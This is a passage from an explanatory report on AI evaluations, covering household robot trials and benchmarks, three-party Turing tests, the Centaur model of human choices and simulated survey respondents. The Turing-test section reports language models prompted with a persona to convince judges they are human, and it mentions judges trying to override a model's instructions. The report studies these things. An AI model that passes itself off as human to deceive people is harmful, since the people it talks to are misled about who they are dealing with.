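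An evaluator at each site made up a task with whatever objects were there. Two systems then attempted it one after the other from the same starting position, and the evaluator didn't know which was which. The team ran 5,699 of these comparisons.

No system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category, such as picking something up, opening something or using a tool. The systems succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. The ratings may exaggerate this difference, because an evaluator who has just watched two robots fail is likely to think the task was hard.

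These rates are far below the 60–80% that Physical Intelligence reports, much as Epic's sepsis model did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own. But Nguyen and colleagues tested the older π0.5, not π0.7, on different robots and tasks, so we can't tell from the difference how much the company's choice of tests raised its figures.

The trials aren't fully independent of the models they tested, because several of the researchers also helped to develop MolmoAct2. That model had the best estimated results of the five vision-language-action models in every category. Hiding the systems' names protects against biased judgements, but it doesn't remove the advantage MolmoAct2 had in the trials that used a robot set-up and training data from its own project.

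In 901 direct comparisons with vision-language-action models, the general-purpose models got further with the task 394 times, got less far 265 times and tied 242 times. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead by 11–12 percentage points of task progress, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5. Training on robot recordings evidently gave the vision-language-action models little advantage on unfamiliar tasks.

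### What local demonstrations add

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well the five vision-language-action models performed after training on the tasks. They recorded 100 remote-controlled demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, fine-tuned the models on them, and gave each model 25 trials per task. The table shows how often each model fully completed the five tasks for each robot.

| Model | Low-cost arm (SO-101) | Research arm (Franka) | Two arms (YAM) | Humanoid (Unitree G1) |
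|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

With the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five models before this training and first after it, so a model's results on unfamiliar tasks are a poor guide to how well it will learn a particular job. But the tasks differed between the two sets of trials, which may explain some of the change in rank.

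The team recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so the test trials were close to the training data. The high scores therefore don't show that these models can cope with a new home. Recording 100 demonstrations might be worthwhile for a factory that needs one movement all day, but a family would need 100 for each chore, and perhaps more after buying a different washing machine.

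A model that learned one skill sometimes failed at a closely related one. After fine-tuning, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer with the Franka arm in all 25 trials but never put a marker pen in its holder. The researchers also stopped two sets of trials with the two-armed robot for safety reasons, one of them after a single attempt.

### Humanoids

The humanoid had to put a plate in a rack, carry a box, fold a towel, load a washing machine and hang up keys. The five models failed all 625 trials. On average, they met between 13% and 23% of the criteria for partial progress.

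People had recorded the demonstrations by controlling the same robot through a virtual-reality headset, so its body could do these tasks. In the trials, the models controlled it.

A company's video of a humanoid doing housework can show that the robot did a task once. Unless the company tells them, viewers can't know how many earlier attempts failed or whether someone off camera was steering the robot. A measured trial needs a fixed number of attempts, a definition of success and a statement of how much of the work people did by remote control.

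### Long household tasks

Real trials are slow, and small errors can add up over a long chore. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark from Stanford, tests long chores in a simulated house, where a robot has to move between rooms and handle several objects in the right order. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) set 50 household tasks, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) set 100. Teams received 200 human demonstrations of each task.

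The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge fully completed 12.4% of the hidden tests, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 winner completed 48.2%, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The time limit also fell in 2026, from twice the average human time to one and a half times.

The 2026 tasks included new ones, but He and colleagues, whose team came second that year, report separate results for the original 50. Their system completed 38.1% of the public test cases for those tasks, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, so the improvement is large even without the new tasks.

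However, this is an improvement at long tasks, not necessarily at unfamiliar ones, because the hidden tests were new instances of tasks that the teams had demonstrations for. He and colleagues also adapted their system closely to the list of 100 tasks, with additions that nobody would have prepared for a chore outside it. They trained 17 sets of extra weights for different groups of tasks, as well as separate sets for picking up, placing, opening and closing, and wrote rules about when the gripper should stay open for particular tasks. Without any of the extra weights, their base model completed 21.3% of the public cases, about half as many as the finished system.

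The simulated robot was also inconsistent, and on a typical run it failed many tasks that it could do. The final system completed only 40.9% of the public cases, although at least one of the team's attempts with various versions of the system had succeeded on 79.5% of them.

Hidden tests are a useful check on teams' own results. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a 45.4% success rate for A²-MEAS on the public cases, but the challenge entry that used this method scored 32.0% on the hidden ones. The versions of A²-MEAS may have differed, so the higher public score isn't necessarily the result of overfitting. The system from He and colleagues did almost equally well on public and hidden cases.

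General-purpose models can also do some of these tasks, but very slowly. In a system described by He and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra used notes prepared from the demonstrations and completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes per task, while the human demonstrations averaged less than six minutes.

### Whether more robot data will close the gap

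The experiment with 104 locations is good evidence for collecting more data. If training in enough homes can make up for never having seen the test rooms, a company might build robots that work in most homes by recording in a few hundred more. But the experiment tested only four fairly simple chores. For complex chores such as cleaning a whole kitchen, Black and colleagues themselves consider it infeasible to record robots in every likely situation.

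Ai and colleagues expanded their training data with videos of people doing chores and recordings of robots that failed. They found that adding data could make a model worse at folding laundry if the new data included slow or clumsy examples. Performance kept improving only when they labelled each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes, so that the model could learn from poor examples without copying them.

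Vision-language-action models are poor at understanding space and following instructions because of limited data and weak generalisation, in the view of He and colleagues. They used a world action model, which learns to predict future camera images together with the robot's movements. It can learn from ordinary video how objects move, without a robot. World action models came second and third in the 2026 challenge. The highest-placed entry described as a vision-language-action model came sixth, with 28.9%.

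This is weak evidence that one type of model is better, because so much of He and colleagues' score came from their additions. The two approaches are also becoming more alike. π0.7, a vision-language-action model, can work with a second model that generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. World models learn from video, which is also data, so their success would not show whether robots need new methods or just more examples of how things move.

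More data may not be enough for tasks that depend on touch. Both of Physical Intelligence's models receive camera images and joint positions, but no signals from touch sensors. A lid that has clicked shut can look exactly like one that hasn't, and if the joint positions are also the same, extra recordings won't teach a model to tell the two apart. In Nguyen and colleagues' trials, π0.5 got a laptop lid nearly closed in all 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 17. Touch might have helped, although the model may have stopped pushing too soon.

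Cameras and joint positions are enough for some delicate work. π0.7, for example, can peel vegetables and fold shirts. Joint positions also carry some information about force, because an arm that meets resistance stops short of its target.

An experiment by Ai and colleagues helps separate the limits of a robot's body from the limits of its model. They tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a large two-armed robot. The model's training data included no recordings of that robot doing laundry. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with that robot, tried the same task by remote control. The model succeeded 80% of the time and the operators 80.6%.

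Most adults can fold a shirt by hand almost every time. The robot's operators knew how to do it and still failed in a fifth of their attempts, so much of the difficulty must have come from working through unfamiliar arms and simple grippers. The operators would probably have improved with practice, but a better model would still be limited by the grippers. New hands with touch sensors might help, though the existing recordings would contain no touch data for training a model to use them.

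The humanoid, by contrast, was limited by the models' skill. People could make its body do all five tasks, but the models couldn't. More training might supply that skill, but Nguyen and colleagues gave every model 100 demonstrations per task, so their results can't show whether 1,000 would have been enough.

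## Systems that imitate or predict human behaviour

A system can do a human task, such as folding a shirt, without being able to pass for a person or predict what people will do. A calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, but in a conversation its instant answer to 3,817 × 462 would show that it isn't a person. A shop's sales forecast can predict how many umbrellas people will buy without resembling a person. Systems that imitate or predict people also have to reproduce human mistakes, which a system that only does people's work should avoid.

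### The three-party Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. A two-party test is easier for the machine because the judge talks to only one partner and can't compare it with another.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants took turns as judge and human witness, and played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted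 young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
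| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Over both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time. Strictly speaking, the model was distinguishable from a person, because anyone who knew this pattern could have chosen the partner who seemed less human and usually been right. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. The real witnesses might have seemed as human as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

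Llama's result with the students is weaker evidence. The researchers counted it as a pass because 45% is not significantly below 50%. But with 108 games the plausible range is about 36% to 55%, so the students may have had some ability to spot the model.

In a later version with 205 Prolific participants, every game lasted 15 minutes, three times as long as before. The researchers used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges still couldn't reliably tell GPT-5 or Llama from the human. They picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

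The persona mattered a great deal, and a person had to supply it. Jones and Bergen chose it after testing five prompts on seven models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires.

A newer model may have less trouble passing as human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and asked it to write its own prompt. They then ran the test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail because its training data probably contained much less Finnish than English. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out that judges have a moderate ability to tell the two apart. The researchers also told the model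 roughly how long each human answer was, so judges had less chance of identifying it by the length of its answers.

### How judges go wrong

Segersven and Henttonen also asked judges to explain their choice after each question. When judges relied on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, wrong choices exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. When they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, right choices exceeded wrong ones by 14 points. Judges who looked for known weaknesses of language models seemed to do better still, with right choices ahead by 29 points, but that figure is based on only 24 answers.

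Colloquial Finnish is a reasonable sign of a human author as long as chatbots write formally. Once a model writes casually, judges who rely on this sign do worse than if they had guessed. They fail in the same way as a model whose shortcut stops working at a new hospital.

Jones and Bergen found that the most accurate judges said something strange, such as a string of nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions. Such messages may work because they are unlike the conversations in the model's training data. But few judges tried them, and those who did may simply have been better at the game.

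### What a short conversation leaves out

A typical conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages of at most 300 characters each, less than a page of text in total. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The games did not require anyone to keep a promise or comfort a friend over several weeks, and participants could not see each other's faces.

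The OECD's scale for social interaction covers much more. It rates four skills: communicating, handling emotions, perceiving social situations and solving social problems. It also considers whether the system has a body, remembers past encounters and has a stable identity. At level 4 of 5, a system can attract a waiter's attention or decide when to interrupt a group. The OECD put GPT-4o at level 2, the same level as Sony's robot dog AIBO, which has a body but is worse at solving social problems. Current models may deserve a higher rating than GPT-4o, which is old, but typed messages could not test most of these abilities in any model.

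The OECD's experts also warn that people tend to believe AI systems are socially responsive when they are not. Judges picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of games, but many did so because they found it sarcastic or rude and didn't expect that of an AI system, rather than because it seemed socially responsive. Passing the test therefore depends on what judges expect of people and machines, and those expectations can change even if the machine doesn't.

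Some tests cover more of social life. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which each participant judged whether the others were human, and some models still passed for people. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and the slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

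Passing for a particular person should be harder still. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of that person's private messages. Twenty of the person's friends and colleagues served as judges. The system competed against the real person in 20 rounds, and judges correctly chose the person in 13. In another 10 rounds, the system and a human friend both imitated the person, and judges preferred the system in 7.

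Neither result differs significantly from chance. With only 20 rounds, the judges' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The rules also helped the impersonators, because players had to discuss set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask about shared memories. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another study, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from someone they knew. Current methods failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers, which suggests that sounding human is much easier than imitating a particular person to someone who knows them.

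### Centaur

A model that predicts behaviour must match the choices people make, including bad ones, but it doesn't need to pass as human. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model designed to predict people's choices in psychology experiments in general.

Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote every experiment as text. In one task, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden. The text describes a tree's leaves and branches, and gives the key the participant pressed and the number of points they won. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict the key presses. This added only 0.15% as many weights as the original model had.

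To measure how well a model predicts, they took the probability p that it gave to each choice a person really made:

error = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower error is better. The table converts each published error into the typical probability the model gave to the actual choices, by raising e to the power of minus the error. For example, if a model gave 80% to one actual choice and 50% to another, the typical probability is about 63%.

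| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Established cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Altered task | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain | 19% | 15% | not tested |

The established models are theories that psychologists developed for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for risky choices. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. Llama, which had no special training in psychology, did about as well as these theories on average, so ordinary text contains a good deal of information about how people choose.

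In the new cover story, participants travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship, but the underlying game was the same. The altered task had three options, whereas similar games in the training data had two, though the training data also included other games with more than three. The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on the US law school admission test. Centaur kept its advantage over Llama in this domain. However, 19% is a low probability, and how good it is depends on how many answers people could choose from.

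Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some experiments by itself, feeding its own choices back into the model. In one game about exploring uncertain options, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another, some people repeat whatever brought a reward, some plan ahead using the structure of the game, and others do both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same mixture, so it reproduced some of the variety among people as well as their average.

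### Predictions without the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to know what the task is. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened in each round.
- They removed everything except the participant's key presses.
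- They replaced the instructions with a command always to output the letter J.

Centaur predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks, even when the instructions were missing or misleading. When it was given only the key presses, it still did significantly better on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

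The key-press test is good evidence that such cues exist. Someone who has pressed the same key five times may be likely to press it again, whatever the task. If this habit is specific to certain experiments, relying on it fits the pattern of a shortcut, because Centaur would make wrong predictions in an experiment where people behave differently.

The other two tests are less convincing. Without instructions, the text still shows which tree appeared, which key the participant pressed and how many points they earned, so a careful reader could work out most of the task. If the participant has already pressed other keys, a good predictor should conclude that they aren't following the command to output J. The participants had never seen that command, so a model that obeyed it would have predicted their choices badly. A better test would give the command to real people and check whether Centaur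 predicts what they do.

Centaur also predicted best in every task when given the original text, so it did make some use of the instructions. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, says four tasks don't refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the criticism but had received no response by publication.

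Centaur's original results show that it did more than memorise its training experiments, since memorisation alone would not have let it do well with new ones. But a habit such as repeating a rewarded choice would carry over when the story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, or when the number of options rose from two to three, so those two tests can't show that Centaur understands the task. Logical reasoning is a stronger test, because knowing the answer to one question should be little help in answering the next.

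### Prediction and explanation

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur would not explain human thinking even if its predictions were perfect. A theory of memory should rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. The method behind Centaur could learn that pattern just as easily if it were in the data.

Binz and colleagues checked whether Centaur is specific to people. In one experiment, participants guessed the moves of either another person or an artificial player. Like the participants, Centaur guessed the person's moves much more accurately (64% correct) than the artificial player's (35%). But this result concerns the finished model, whereas Orr and colleagues object to the method, which could have produced an equally good model of some other creature.

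They also point out that Centaur and the participants didn't do the same experiments. In a Go/No-Go task, for example, people watch a screen and must press a key quickly or hold back, while Centaur reads a description. At the time of their critique, nobody had tested whether people behave the same way when given the written version.

Other critics report that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. A shortcut is unlikely to explain the digit recall, where the model fails to imitate people because it does the task too well. A language model can easily copy a long string because the whole string is in its context window, and fine-tuning on ordinary experiments may have done little to make it forget.

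### Simulated survey respondents

If language models could predict people's opinions, researchers could survey thousands of simulated respondents at little cost. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a large test of this idea by Peng and colleagues, who ran 19 preregistered studies of "digital twins". Each twin was a language model given more than 500 of one person's earlier answers.

Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses correlated with those of the real people at only 0.20. If responses follow a bell curve, the twins would rank two people who differ in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect twin would not reach a correlation of 1, because people's answers vary from day to day. But a model with no information about the individual did only modestly worse than the twins, so those 500 answers added little.

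A model can predict a group's average answer accurately while making large errors about individuals. If 950 people rate a policy at 4 out of 5 and 50 people rate it at 1, a model that answers 4 for everyone misses the average by only 0.15 points but is wrong by 3 points about everyone in the smaller group. If half the people answer 1 and half answer 5, a model that always answers 3 gets the average exactly right but every individual answer wrong.

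Peng and colleagues call the twins' failure to capture what distinguishes one person from another "insufficient individuation". A shortcut could contribute to it, for example if a twin answered from a stereotype of the person's age group, but it can also happen without one. When a model has little information relevant to a question, the guess with the lowest expected error for each person is close to the average. If the guesses that minimise squared error have a correlation of 0.20 with people's real answers, they have only a fifth of the spread of those answers. A model can restore the spread by choosing answers at random in realistic proportions, but this increases its errors about individuals.

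Twins might improve with more relevant information, but they may also make poor use of what they have. Researchers could test this by giving the same 500 answers to an ordinary statistical model. If it predicted people much better than the twins did, that would show that the twins use the answers poorly.
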